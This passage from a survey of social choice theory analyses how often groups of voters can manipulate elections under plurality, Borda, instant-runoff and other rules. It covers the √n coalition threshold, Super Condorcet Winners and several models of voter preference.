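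Borda does better than instant-runoff voting on this measure, although it is manipulable at more profiles in small electorates with three alternatives. The two measures can disagree because leverage ignores how likely each profile is, so it can reflect elections that hardly ever happen. With a million voters, plurality's leverage is half a million. That figure describes an election in which two candidates share nearly all the votes and the manipulator supports a third with almost none. Such elections are familiar in countries with two large parties but practically impossible under impartial culture. When two of three alternatives tie for the lead under that model, the third is typically only a few hundred votes behind, so a few hundred extra honest ballots would usually be enough to elect it.

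## Manipulation by groups of voters

A few hundred voters in an electorate of a million can often change the winner by coordinating their ballots. A profile is coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters can change their ballots together and elect an alternative that every member prefers to the honest winner. The share of such profiles is the coalitional manipulation rate. In Borda's election with 21 voters, for example, two of the voters with the ranking cba can elect b instead of a under plurality by voting for b.

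In a large electorate of n voters, the leading alternatives are rarely within a vote or two of each other. Under impartial culture, however, they are nearly always within a few multiples of √n votes, and a group of that size is a tiny part of the electorate.

### The √n threshold

Under plurality with three alternatives, each supporter of the third alternative who switches to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by one, so a group must be about as large as the lead to change the result. With a million voters, the lead averages about 490 votes, while about 167,000 voters would gain by switching. As the electorate grows, the required group gets larger but makes up a smaller proportion of the voters.

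*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) proved that √n is the threshold for all scoring rules. It considered B manipulators who know the other n ballots and want to elect a particular alternative. Like a group of fixed size, they can overturn only a narrow lead. The probability of a lead that narrow is at most of order B/√n, so a group much smaller than √n is almost always powerless. This half of the result requires only that the other voters choose independently and that each is at least a little unpredictable.

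For groups much larger than √n, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assumed that the other voters all draw their rankings from the same distribution. If several alternatives tie for the highest expected score, as all of them do under impartial culture, the group can almost always elect any one of these. Its members all rank that alternative first and take turns ranking each rival last, which lowers every rival's score relative to it. A group of B voters fails with probability at most of order e^(−dB²/n), where d is a positive constant. If one alternative has a higher expected score than the rest, the group can almost never change the result unless it makes up a substantial fraction of the electorate. The √n threshold therefore depends on the other voters not favouring a single alternative on average.

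According to Lirong Xia, Peleg remarked in a 1979 footnote that his limit theorem also covers groups that grow more slowly than √n, where n is the number of voters. Slinko found a rate for scoring rules that give each place more points than the one below it. If the group has order n^α members, with α below 1/2, the probability that it can manipulate is at most of order n^(α − 1/2). In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), Xia and Vincent Conitzer introduced the class of generalised scoring rules and extended Slinko's rate to nearly every rule in use.

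The probability can fall very slowly as n grows when α is close to 1/2. With a million voters and α = 0.4, the group has about 250 members and n^(α − 1/2) is still 0.25. Limiting the group to fewer than √n voters therefore offers little protection unless the group is much smaller than √n.

### Groups close to the threshold

These theorems leave out groups of exactly order √n. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) examines how the power of a group of c√n voters changes as c grows.

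Their first result covers every anonymous rule under which each alternative wins with at least some fixed probability ε. If c is large enough, a group of c√n voters chosen in advance can almost always elect any alternative it likes. The proof uses the number of ballots that would have to change for a given alternative, *a*, to win. Changing one ballot alters this number by at most one, so by a general inequality it is within order √n of its average at nearly all profiles. The number is zero wherever *a* wins, and *a* wins at a fraction of at least ε of profiles, so the average must be at most of order √n. Changing some fixed multiple of √n ballots is therefore enough to elect *a* at nearly every profile.

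The ballots that need to change may belong to people outside the group. But under an anonymous rule, only the number of ballots with each ranking matters, so group members can make the same changes if enough of them hold each ranking. A large enough random group almost always has enough such members.

The proof uses a far larger value of c than familiar rules require. For three alternatives that are equally likely to win, its 90 per cent guarantee requires a group of about 386√n voters, which is smaller than the electorate only when there are more than about 149,000 voters. Under plurality, about 1.7√n voters are enough.

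The second result applies to generalised scoring rules. For small c, the probability that any group of c√n voters can change the winner is at most a constant times c. As c grows, the probability rises smoothly and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite c. The result fails for some other anonymous rules. Under the rule that settles majority cycles by whether a count is odd or even, one voter can change the result at nearly every profile with a cycle, so the probability does not approach zero as c does.

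The smoothness of the transition matters to whether computational difficulty can protect an election. In several well-known hard problems, such as satisfiability, the hardest cases occur near a sudden jump from solvable to unsolvable. Procaccia and Rosenschein suspected that if manipulation were ever reliably hard, it would be for groups of about √n voters. But Walsh found a smooth transition in simulations of antiplurality, without a concentration of hard cases, and Mossel and colleagues later proved that the transition is smooth in general. They take this as a sign that manipulation is easy to compute in practice. Their argument relies on an analogy with other problems and does not bound computation time.

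Most of these theorems are about whether a group has the power to change the winner. Its members might not want to use that power. Xia's theorem requires every member to prefer the new winner. Under impartial culture, with a fixed number of alternatives, the probability that some group of at most B voters can manipulate is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

The theorem covers the same rules as Xia's result for single voters. Until the group reaches about √n members, each additional member raises the probability of manipulation by an amount of order 1/√n. For plurality with three alternatives, a group of B voters, with B much smaller than √n, can manipulate about B times as often as one voter can. With 10,000 voters, a group of ten can manipulate almost 15 per cent of the time.

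"Of order" allows for a constant factor, so the theorem does not imply that groups larger than √n nearly always succeed. Under some rules, a substantial share of profiles cannot be manipulated by a group of any size.

It is harder for a group to make the lowest-scoring alternative win, because that alternative must be close behind all m − 1 others at once. Xia proves that, for groups above a certain fixed size, the probability of success is of order min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1) under every scoring rule with whole-number points except antiplurality, under which success is impossible. With three alternatives, doubling a small group therefore roughly quadruples its chance of success.

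### The smallest group that can manipulate

Rules with the same √n threshold can require groups of quite different sizes. Pritchard and Wilson showed how to calculate, for any given scoring rule, the size of the smallest group that can manipulate it in a large electorate under impartial culture.

Finding this group exactly is complicated, because voters with different rankings can help in different ways and only some rankings may be available. For example, suppose eight voters use the Borda rule. Two have the ranking acb, two abc, three bca and one cab, so a scores 9, b scores 8 and c scores 7. Nobody can help b, because the only voters who prefer b to a already rank b first and a last. But if all three voters with the ranking bca report cba, c wins with 10 points.

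In a large electorate, about n/m! voters hold each ranking, far more than the roughly √n voters a group needs. Pritchard and Wilson show that it is then enough to consider groups of voters who rank the runner-up, b, immediately above the winner, a, and who try to elect b.

Scale the points so that a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, and let wᵢ be the value of place i. Let zᵢ be the number of recruits who honestly rank b in place i and a in place i + 1. The smallest group is then the solution of a linear program, up to a fixed number of voters. It minimises z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ₋₁ subject to two conditions:

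- the sum of (1 − wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁)zᵢ is at least a's lead over b;
- the sum of (1 − wᵢ)zᵢ is at least the average score minus b's score.

A recruit who moves b to the top adds 1 − wᵢ to b's score, and moving a to the bottom takes wᵢ₊₁ from a's score. The first condition therefore lets b catch a. The second lets b reach the average score of all the alternatives. b must reach this average to win, and reaching it is also enough for the group to lift b above a without helping some third alternative too much.

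Under plurality, the number of recruits needed to erase a's lead over b equals that lead. Under Borda with m candidates and the usual points, it is the lead divided by m − 2, because each recruit can reduce the lead by m − 2 points.

Under antiplurality, a voter who prefers b to a already ranks b above last place, so no recruit can raise b's score. Recruits can only move last places from other alternatives to a. If b has more last places than average, some other alternative will have fewer however the recruits vote, so no group can make b win. With three alternatives, this protects half of all profiles from manipulation by groups. With four, it protects about 18 per cent, and Pritchard and Wilson found that the advantage almost disappears with six.

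The table shows how often a group of limited size can manipulate with three alternatives, according to their formulas for large electorates.

| Largest group allowed | With 10,000 voters | Plurality | Borda | Antiplurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1√n | 10 | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.25√n | 25 | 34% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5√n | 50 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| √n | 100 | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 2√n | 200 | 99.8% | 93% | 50% |

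Of the three rules, Borda is the hardest for small groups to manipulate, and antiplurality is the hardest for large ones. Plurality is the easiest for groups of every size. It remains easier to manipulate than Borda for any number of alternatives, but the difference narrows as that number grows. The next table gives the average size of the smallest group that can manipulate the result when there are 10,000 voters. Half-approval gives one point to each alternative in the top half of a ballot, rounded down if m is odd, so with three alternatives it is the same as plurality.

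| Alternatives | Plurality | Borda | Half-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 85 | 49 |
| 4 | 37 | 47 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 37 |
| 6 | 26 | 29 | 34 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 28 |

With five or more alternatives, it takes a larger group of voters to manipulate half-approval than Borda. Pritchard and Slinko found that the best scoring rule also changes at five alternatives when rules are compared by a related measure, the average threshold coalition size. Results for three alternatives are therefore a poor guide to elections with many. Pritchard and Wilson add that impartial culture is least convincing in such elections, because it makes all the alternatives about equally popular.

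### Groups of any size

If the group can be any size, plurality is manipulable at almost every profile under impartial culture. The runner-up trails by order √n votes, while a fixed share of the n voters would gain by helping it win.

Kim and Roush (1996) studied this limit for several rules in *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026), they found that the coalitional manipulation rate approaches 100 per cent for maximin and for every scoring rule except antiplurality. The rate also approaches 100 per cent for Coombs's rule when there are three alternatives.

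The result for maximin means that a group of voters can make a candidate lose even if that candidate is the Condorcet winner. Suppose there are 6,000 voters, with about 1,000 holding each of the six rankings, and a narrowly beats both b and c. The voters with the rankings bac and cba all prefer b to a. If they report bca, c beats a by about 4,000 to 2,000, and b beats c by the same margin. b still loses narrowly to a, but a and c now each have a much larger defeat, so b wins.

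Kim and Roush also asked how likely an anonymous and neutral rule could be to resist manipulation by every group, ignoring a share of profiles that approaches zero as the number of voters grows, such as those with ties. With three alternatives, the highest achievable probability is strictly between 0 and 1. So no such rule can avoid manipulation by groups at almost all profiles, but some can avoid it at a share of profiles that does not shrink to zero.

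Dominique Lepelley and Fabrice Valognes showed in 1999 that the two-round runoff is one of them. With three alternatives, its rate approaches about 17 per cent. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that with four or more, the rate approaches 100 per cent.

Their proof can be illustrated with 2,400 voters and four alternatives. Suppose the rankings are spread almost evenly and c wins. About 1,200 voters prefer a to c. They agree that 840 of them will put a first and the other 360 will put b first. First places are then approximately:

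| a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 660 | 600 | 300 |

The final is between a and b. Of the 1,200 voters outside the group, about 400 prefer a to b, so a wins by about 1,240 to 1,160. In general, more than 2/3 of the group must put a first for a to win the final, and less than (m − 1)/m of the group must do so for b to reach it. Both conditions can hold when m is at least four. When m is three, both limits are 2/3, and small random differences between the alternatives determine whether manipulation is possible.

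This plan involves half the electorate, but a group of order √n can also succeed. Voters with the ranking dabc can move a to the top, and voters with the ranking dbac can move b to the top, until both a and b have more first places than c. Everyone in the group prefers both finalists, a and b, to c. The extra first places come from d, which is why the fourth alternative matters. With only three alternatives, a and b split the first places that c does not have, so they cannot both overtake c if it has more than a third of the total.

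### The Super Condorcet Winner

Instant-runoff voting keeps some of its protection with more alternatives because a group has to get c eliminated, which requires a round in which c has fewer first places than every other remaining alternative. De Panafieu and colleagues analyse this using the Super Condorcet Winner, a concept from Durand's earlier work. A Super Condorcet Winner is an alternative that, when the ballots are recounted for only it and some of its rivals, has more than half of the first places against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on.

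Every Super Condorcet Winner is a Condorcet winner, but the reverse is not true. The Condorcet winner in Borda's election with 21 voters is not a Super Condorcet Winner, because it has only six first places, below the average of seven.

If c is a Super Condorcet Winner, it has more first places than average among any set of remaining alternatives, so it is never last and wins under instant-runoff voting when everyone is honest. No group can manipulate the vote to elect an alternative w that all its members prefer to c. To succeed, the group must get c eliminated in some round while w remains. Since every member prefers w to c, none of them would honestly rank c first among the alternatives left in that round. Everyone else still votes honestly, so c keeps more than the average number of first places and survives.

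The harder part of the proof is the reverse. De Panafieu and colleagues show that, under impartial culture, if no Super Condorcet Winner exists, a group can almost always manipulate a large instant-runoff election. Suppose 12,000 voters rank three alternatives, with about 2,000 holding each ranking, and the first places are 4,060 for a, 3,950 for b and 3,990 for c. If everyone is honest, b goes out first, and suppose c then beats a. c has fewer first places than the average of 4,000. If 41 voters with the ranking abc report bac, the totals become:

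| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 4,019 | 3,991 | 3,990 |

Now c goes out first. The 41 voters ranked c last, so they prefer either possible winner of the final to c. If c had started with 4,010 first places, a and b would have had only 7,990 between them, too few for both to overtake c.

With more alternatives, the group needs two parts, both made up of voters who rank c last. The plan starts from a set of alternatives in which c has no more than the average number of first places. One part of the group moves the alternatives outside this set down their ballots, so that those alternatives are eliminated first. The other part redistributes first places among c's remaining rivals until each has more than c. Together, the two parts need only slightly more than √n voters. In a large electorate, enough voters almost always hold the required rankings, and c is almost always at least the vote or two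 below the average that ensures the plan works.

So the limiting rate for instant-runoff voting is the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists. With three alternatives, c must satisfy three conditions: a majority over a, a majority over b, and more than a third of first places. In a large electorate, the three margins behave like normal variables. The correlation is 1/3 between the two majorities and 1/√2 between each majority and the first places. A standard formula gives the probability that all three margins are positive:

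1/8 + (arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2))/(4π) ≈ 0.277.

Counting all three alternatives, a Super Condorcet Winner exists with probability 0.831, so the manipulation rate is 0.169. About 0.088 of this comes from profiles with no Condorcet winner, and the remaining 0.081 from profiles where the Condorcet winner is ranked first by too few voters to qualify.

With m alternatives, there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 conditions, or 8,191 when m is 14. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated the probabilities numerically and checked them against simulations of 100,000 elections for each tested combination of voters and alternatives. The table gives the limiting rates.

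| Alternatives | Instant-runoff | Two-round runoff | Plurality, Borda and maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 62.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |

The rate for instant-runoff voting is below 100 per cent for every fixed number of alternatives, but it approaches 100 per cent as alternatives are added, because even an ordinary Condorcet winner becomes rare. Instant-runoff voting therefore has a large advantage over the other rules with three or four serious contenders, but a small one with fourteen. Nobody has determined whether another anonymous and neutral rule could have a lower rate.

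### Coordination and regret

Large groups of voters may be unable to coordinate in this way, because they would need to know how everyone else was going to vote, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. Under plurality, the plan can be simply for a third party's supporters to vote for the runner-up, but under instant-runoff it may require different voters to cast different false ballots, with the number of each correct to within a few votes.

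De Panafieu and colleagues accept that such coordination may be unrealistic. Following Durand's 2015 doctoral thesis and a 2024 paper by Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki, they interpret the coalitional manipulation rate as a measure of regret. After everyone votes honestly, some voters discover that they could have elected a candidate they all preferred by voting differently. In the example with 12,000 voters, the 41 voters need never have met, and nobody had to predict the count. They only need the published ballots to see that they could have got a better result.

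This interpretation answers the objection about coordination, but it also limits what can be concluded from the rate. A rate of 100 per cent for plurality means that almost every large election under impartial culture leaves some group with a reason for regret, not that groups will manipulate almost every election. An election also counts the same towards the rate whether the regret affects 41 people or a third of the electorate.

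The regret also depends on assuming that nobody else would have reacted. When two of Borda's 21 voters switch from c to b under plurality, b wins with nine first places. The seven voters with the ranking acb like b least, and if they respond by putting c first, c wins with 11.

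## Other assumptions about how preferences are distributed

Under impartial culture, every large election is close. With a million voters and three alternatives, the average plurality lead is about 490 votes. If each voter were one percentage point more likely to put a first than b, a's lead over b would average 10,000 votes, about 12 times the typical random fluctuation. A few hundred voters would then have practically no chance of electing b. The rates in the previous sections may therefore largely measure how often the model produces near-ties.

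Boehmer and colleagues find it worrying that 16.2 per cent of the papers on ranked ballots that they surveyed used only impartial culture. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) compares simulated elections by how often each candidate appears in each place on the ballot, and plots similar elections close together. Elections drawn from impartial culture fill only a small area of the map, so experiments limited to them miss many other possible elections.

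### Impartial culture as a worst case

Gehrlein and Lepelley defend impartial culture on the grounds that it exaggerates the frequency of majority cycles, and a theorem supports this claim. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) considered voters who draw their rankings of three alternatives independently from the same population. They showed that, as the number of voters grows without limit, no population produces cycles more often than impartial culture unless the population's own majority preferences already form a cycle.

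If the population has a clear majority on some pair and no cycle of its own, a cycle among the voters would have to reverse a majority, and in a large electorate this almost never happens. That leaves populations that are evenly split on every pair. For each alternative, take the correlation between its lead over one rival and its lead over the other. A single ranking contributes +1 for its top alternative, which is ahead in both comparisons, +1 for its bottom alternative, which is behind in both, and −1 for the one in the middle. The three correlations r₁, r₂ and r₃ therefore add up to 1 for any mixture of strict rankings. The probability of a cycle in a large electorate is

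1/4 − (arcsin r₁ + arcsin r₂ + arcsin r₃)/(2π).

The sum of the arcsines is smallest when all three correlations are 1/3, as they are under impartial culture. The formula then gives Guilbaud's 8.77 per cent. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for more than three alternatives.

The theorem holds in the limit as the number of voters grows, but not for electorates of a fixed size. Suppose each voter has the ranking abc with probability 0.52, and cab or bca with probability 0.24 each. Majorities of this population prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c (the last by 52 to 48), so there is no cycle. But among 101 voters, a majority prefers c to a about 34 per cent of the time, and this produces a cycle because majorities nearly always still prefer a to b and b to c. With 10,001 voters, a majority prefers c to a only 0.003 per cent of the time.

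How much of this applies to manipulation depends on how many voters manipulate together. Xia proves that under any generalised scoring rule, a group of at most B of the n voters can manipulate with probability at most of order min(B/√n, 1). The bound holds when voters' rankings are independent and each voter has at least some fixed positive probability of holding each ranking, even if the distributions differ between voters. Familiar rules reach this order under impartial culture, so for small groups, no other distribution that meets these conditions makes manipulation more likely by more than a constant factor.

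The constant can be larger under other distributions, though. In one example, voters form three equal blocs, each loyal to a different alternative. Each voter puts their bloc's alternative first with probability 0.9 and each of the others first with probability 0.05. The alternatives get equal votes on average, as under impartial culture, but each voter is more predictable, so the leads vary less. The variance of a's lead over b is 0.185n instead of 0.667n. Any particular narrow lead is then about 1.9 times as likely, and so is manipulation by one voter under plurality.

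For groups of unlimited size, the defence can fail completely. Under impartial culture, such groups can manipulate instant-runoff voting with three alternatives at 16.9 per cent of profiles. But suppose 40 per cent of a population have the ranking acb, 35 per cent have bca, and 25 per cent put c first, split evenly between cab and cba. Instant-runoff voting eliminates c and elects a over b by 52.5 to 47.5. The 60 per cent who prefer c to a can make c win outright if they all put it first. In a large electorate drawn from this population, a group can almost always manipulate the result, even though c is a clear Condorcet winner and no contest is close to a tie.

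Nor is there a minimum rate of manipulation that holds for every distribution, because a distribution can include only safe profiles, as Friedgut and colleagues pointed out. For plurality, it is enough to draw one ranking at random and give it to every voter. Each voter, considered alone, is still equally likely to hold any ranking, and each alternative is equally likely to win, but everyone always gets their first choice. (A few perverse rules have no safe profiles to choose from. If the rule elects voter 1's last choice, voter 1 can always gain by lying.)

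### Impartial anonymous culture

Under impartial anonymous culture, every tally is equally likely. A tally records how many voters hold each ranking, but not which voters hold it. With three voters and three alternatives there are 56 tallies. Under impartial culture, three abc ballots have probability 1/216, while one ballot each of abc, bca and cab has probability 6/216, because six profiles produce that tally. Under impartial anonymous culture, each of these tallies has probability 1/56, so voters agree with one another more often. Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is manipulable at six of the 56 tallies, or 10.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent under impartial culture.

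Voters now draw from an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking, each a different colour. Each voter puts back the ball they drew with another of the same colour, so rankings drawn early become more common. This is equivalent to first picking a population, with every division among the m! rankings equally likely, and then drawing the voters from it. Most populations picked this way have a clear favourite, so the winner's lead is usually a sizeable fraction of n instead of a few multiples of √n. Because the leads are spread over a range of order n, the probability of any particular narrow lead is only of order 1/n.

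Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* proves a bound for all scoring rules and for rules that eliminate alternatives in rounds according to their scores. With n voters, the share of tallies at which some group of k voters can change the winner is at most a constant times k/n, where the constant depends on the rule and the number of alternatives.

The proof counts tallies. If a first place is worth w points, k voters can change any score by at most kw, so they can affect the result only if two relevant scores are within 2kw of each other. For each pair of alternatives, that leaves 4kw + 1 possible values of the lead. Each value gives an equation that the tally must satisfy. If there were only two rankings, at most one of the n + 1 tallies could satisfy it. With more rankings, the equation still fixes one of the numbers in the tally once the others are known, which reduces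 the number of possible tallies by a factor of order n. Slinko makes this precise by induction on the number of rankings.

A group of on the order of √n voters has a substantial chance of manipulating the result under impartial culture, but under impartial anonymous culture the group must be a fixed fraction of the electorate. Slinko attributes the difference to voters being more similar under impartial anonymous culture, which makes close elections less likely.

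With three alternatives and one voter manipulating, the manipulable share is exactly of order 1/n. Slinko cites calculations by Pierre Favardin, Dominique Lepelley and Jérôme Serais that give a share of about 25/(12n) for Borda and 5/(4n) for Copeland's rule. A similar calculation for plurality counts the tallies that give the three alternatives A, B and C first places, of which there are (A + 1)(B + 1)(C + 1). Summing these over the results where two alternatives are nearly level and the third is behind gives a share of about 3.1/n. With 10,000 voters, that is 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent under impartial culture.

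Large groups can still manipulate elections, but less often than under impartial culture. With three alternatives and groups of any size, the share of elections that can be manipulated approaches 7/24 (29 per cent) for plurality, 3/16 (19 per cent) for Copeland's rule and about one half for Borda as the number of voters grows. Under impartial culture, it approaches 100 per cent for plurality and Borda.

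Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, compared eight rules for three alternatives while varying how similar the voters' preferences tend to be. This similarity can heavily affect which rules are harder for groups to manipulate, but instant-runoff voting was the least manipulable at every level of similarity. The population with the squeezed-out candidate c does not contradict this, because it is a single population and the paper's rates are averages over many.

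### The perturbed culture

Under impartial anonymous culture, any favourite arises by chance, whereas the perturbed culture has a favourite fixed in advance. Each voter has the ranking abc… with probability θ and otherwise has a uniformly random ranking. The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to study majority cycles, which disappear from large electorates whenever θ is above zero.

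Durand uses it to study manipulation by groups of any size. Under plurality, a expects a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. The voters who prefer some rival, say b, to a make up a share (1 − θ)/2, because half of the random rankings put b above a and the shared ranking does not. If all these voters put b first, b wins when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Multiplying by 2m and collecting terms gives θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2). In a large electorate the actual shares are almost always very close to the expected ones, so the manipulation rate approaches 100 per cent when θ is below this threshold and zero when θ is above it.

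With three alternatives, the threshold for θ is 1/7. Among 3,000 voters with θ = 10 per cent, about 1,200 put a first and 1,350 prefer b to a, so b's supporters can win. With θ = 20 per cent, about 1,400 put a first and 1,200 prefer b to a, so b's supporters cannot win.

Manipulating the two-round runoff is harder, because the group must again get two alternatives, b and another alternative d, ahead of the honest winner, a. Voters outside the group give b no first places, because they all prefer a to b, but they give d a share (1 − θ)/(2m) of first places. To bring both b and d level with a, the group needs a total share of 2θ + 3(1 − θ)/(2m). It has (1 − θ)/2, which is enough only if θ is at most (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

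For instant-runoff voting the threshold is zero. When k alternatives remain, alternative a has θ + (1 − θ)/k of the first places. This is above the average of 1/k for every k, so a is a Super Condorcet Winner and no group can manipulate the result.

| Alternatives | Plurality | Two-round runoff | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.9% | 0% |
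| Limit as m grows | 33.3% | 20.0% | 0% |

The limiting rate for instant-runoff voting with ten alternatives is 88 per cent under impartial culture and zero for every positive θ. The change is more gradual in a finite electorate. If θ is one per cent and there are 10,000 voters, a's lead over b averages 100 votes, which is the size of a typical random fluctuation, so b beats a head-to-head about 16 per cent of the time. With a million voters, the average lead is ten times the typical fluctuation. Durand proves that, away from the threshold, the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast in n, at a speed that depends on the distance from the threshold.

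The model favours instant-runoff voting in one respect. The alternative at the top of the shared ranking has both the most first places and a majority over every rival, so a popular compromise candidate with few first places, like c in the earlier example, arises only by chance.

### One voter under the perturbed culture

A single voter has far less power than a large group. Under plurality, each voter still adds +1, −1 or 0 to a's lead over a given rival, but the average contribution is now θ instead of zero. One voter can manipulate only if a's lead over some rival is at most one vote, but the average lead is θn.

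Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far below its average. For contributions between −1 and +1, a shortfall of t or more has probability at most e^(−t²/(2n)). Setting t = θn − 1 and adding up the m − 1 rivals gives, whenever θn is greater than 1,

probability that one voter can manipulate ≤ (m − 1) × e^θ × e^(−θ²n/2).

For any fixed θ above zero, this falls exponentially in n. The table compares the three models for plurality with three alternatives.

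| Voters | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture | Perturbed culture, θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.0031 | below 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.00031 | below 10⁻²¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0000031 | below 10⁻²¹⁷¹ |

A θ of 10 per cent is below the plurality threshold of 1/7, so in large elections some group can almost always manipulate even though a single voter almost never can. The last column also shows that the inverse-polynomial lower bounds for impartial culture do not extend to this model. Plurality is far from every strategy-proof rule under impartial culture, yet a modest, fixed amount of agreement makes its manipulable share shrink faster than any inverse polynomial.

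### Families of rules

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) calculates the thresholds for the other standard ranked-ballot rules. Several rules with quite different definitions have the same threshold.

| Rules | Threshold | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 14.3% | 18.2% | 22.9% |
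| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 25.0% | 27.3% | 31.0% |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 25.0% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 25.0% | 40.0% | 72.7% |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 33.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Antiplurality | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For Slater's rule with three alternatives and Copeland's with three or four, the threshold depends on how ties are broken.)

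The rules in the maximin family all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method resolve cycles by giving priority to large majorities, while Young's rule elects the alternative that could become the Condorcet winner by removing the fewest ballots. As in the earlier maximin example, a group backing b moves a below a third alternative, d, so that only the voters who truly prefer a to both b and d still support a against d. These voters make up a share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the electorate. The plan fails if this share is larger than b's support against a, (1 − θ)/2, which happens when θ is above 1/7.

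If the same share θ + (1 − θ)/3 is more than half the electorate, the group cannot hide that a is the Condorcet winner. This happens when θ is above 1/4, so no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can have a threshold higher than 1/4. Black's, Slater's and Copeland's rules have a threshold of exactly 1/4. Slater's rule finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results and elects the alternative ranked first.

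Rules in the Baldwin family combine the sizes of several head-to-head results. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, Kemeny's picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and Dodgson's elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on ballots to become the Condorcet winner. The group can offset a's genuine lead over b with false defeats of a by all m − 2 other alternatives, so a needs more support as m grows.

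Borda does badly because voters with the shared ranking give alternative a only one point more than b, while each manipulator can give m − 1 points to b and none to a. This imbalance grows with the number of alternatives. The two-round runoff has a lower threshold than maximin with up to eight alternatives, the same threshold with nine, and a higher one with ten or more.

Antiplurality is the clearest exception to the idea that agreement among voters protects an election from manipulation. With three alternatives, groups can manipulate it at half of all profiles under impartial culture, but at nearly all profiles in a large electorate when θ is anywhere between zero and one. The shared ranking gives c many extra last places but leaves a and b level, so a group can rank the winner last without any risk of electing c. Durand regards this as a peculiarity of the model, in which a and b are equally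 likely to be ranked last, and suggests the Mallows model as an alternative for such rules. In that model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. A preliminary analysis in Durand's earlier paper indicates that the zero threshold for instant-runoff voting also holds in the Mallows model.

### An adversary chooses the distributions

Xia's semi-random model uses a set of distributions over rankings instead of a single one. Each distribution gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter one of these distributions to make manipulation as likely as possible, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. If the set contains only the uniform distribution, the model is impartial culture.

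For a generalised scoring rule, consider the chance that a group of at most B voters can change the winner from one particular alternative to another that they all prefer. Xia proves that the highest probability the adversary can achieve behaves in one of four ways as n grows:

- It is zero, because no profile allows the change. For example, no group can elect the alternative with the most last places under antiplurality.
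- It is exponentially small in n, however large the group.
- It is of the order of a fixed power of 1/n for one voter, and any growth with B stops once the group reaches order √n.
- It is exponentially small until B reaches a certain share of the electorate, and above that share it no longer shrinks exponentially.

Plurality with three alternatives illustrates the last three. Under impartial culture, the probability of manipulation rises with the group's size until it has about √n members. Under the perturbed culture with θ = 10 per cent, a leads b by about 10 per cent of the electorate, and about 15 per cent rank the alternatives cba and could switch to b. A group smaller than 10 per cent has an exponentially small chance of succeeding, and a larger one almost always succeeds. If θ is 20 per cent, the lead is 20 per cent but only about 13 per cent could switch, so the chance is exponentially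 small for groups of every size.

Which pattern applies depends on whether the adversary can bring the average voter to a tie between the two outcomes. In one of Xia's examples, which uses the Borda rule, the adversary assigns each voter one of two distributions. The first gives probability 1/4 to each of abc, acb and bca and 1/12 to each of the other rankings, and the second swaps these probabilities. If every voter draws from the first, a leads b by an average of n/6 points and a single voter's chance is exponentially small. If the adversary assigns half the voters to each distribution, the average is uniform and the chance is of order 1/√n, as under impartial culture.

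The theorem does not cover groups very close to the critical share in the fourth pattern. It also excludes populations with strictly single-peaked preferences, because it requires every ranking to have some chance and in these populations some rankings never occur. Xia partly addresses this, and the assumption that voters draw independently, by adding a second adversary who can alter a fixed fraction of the ballots after the draw. If the first adversary can make the average uniform, one voter can manipulate under the familiar rules with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, however small that fraction is. One per cent of a million ballots is 10,000, about twenty times the average plurality lead under impartial culture, so the second adversary can nearly always create a near-tie.

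## Recorded ballots and experiments with voters

Real preferences may not follow any of these models, so several researchers have replaced the random rankings with ones that people gave in surveys, film ratings and elections. Most of these studies measure how often a group of voters could manipulate the result, which differs from how many voters would expect to gain by lying and how many do lie.

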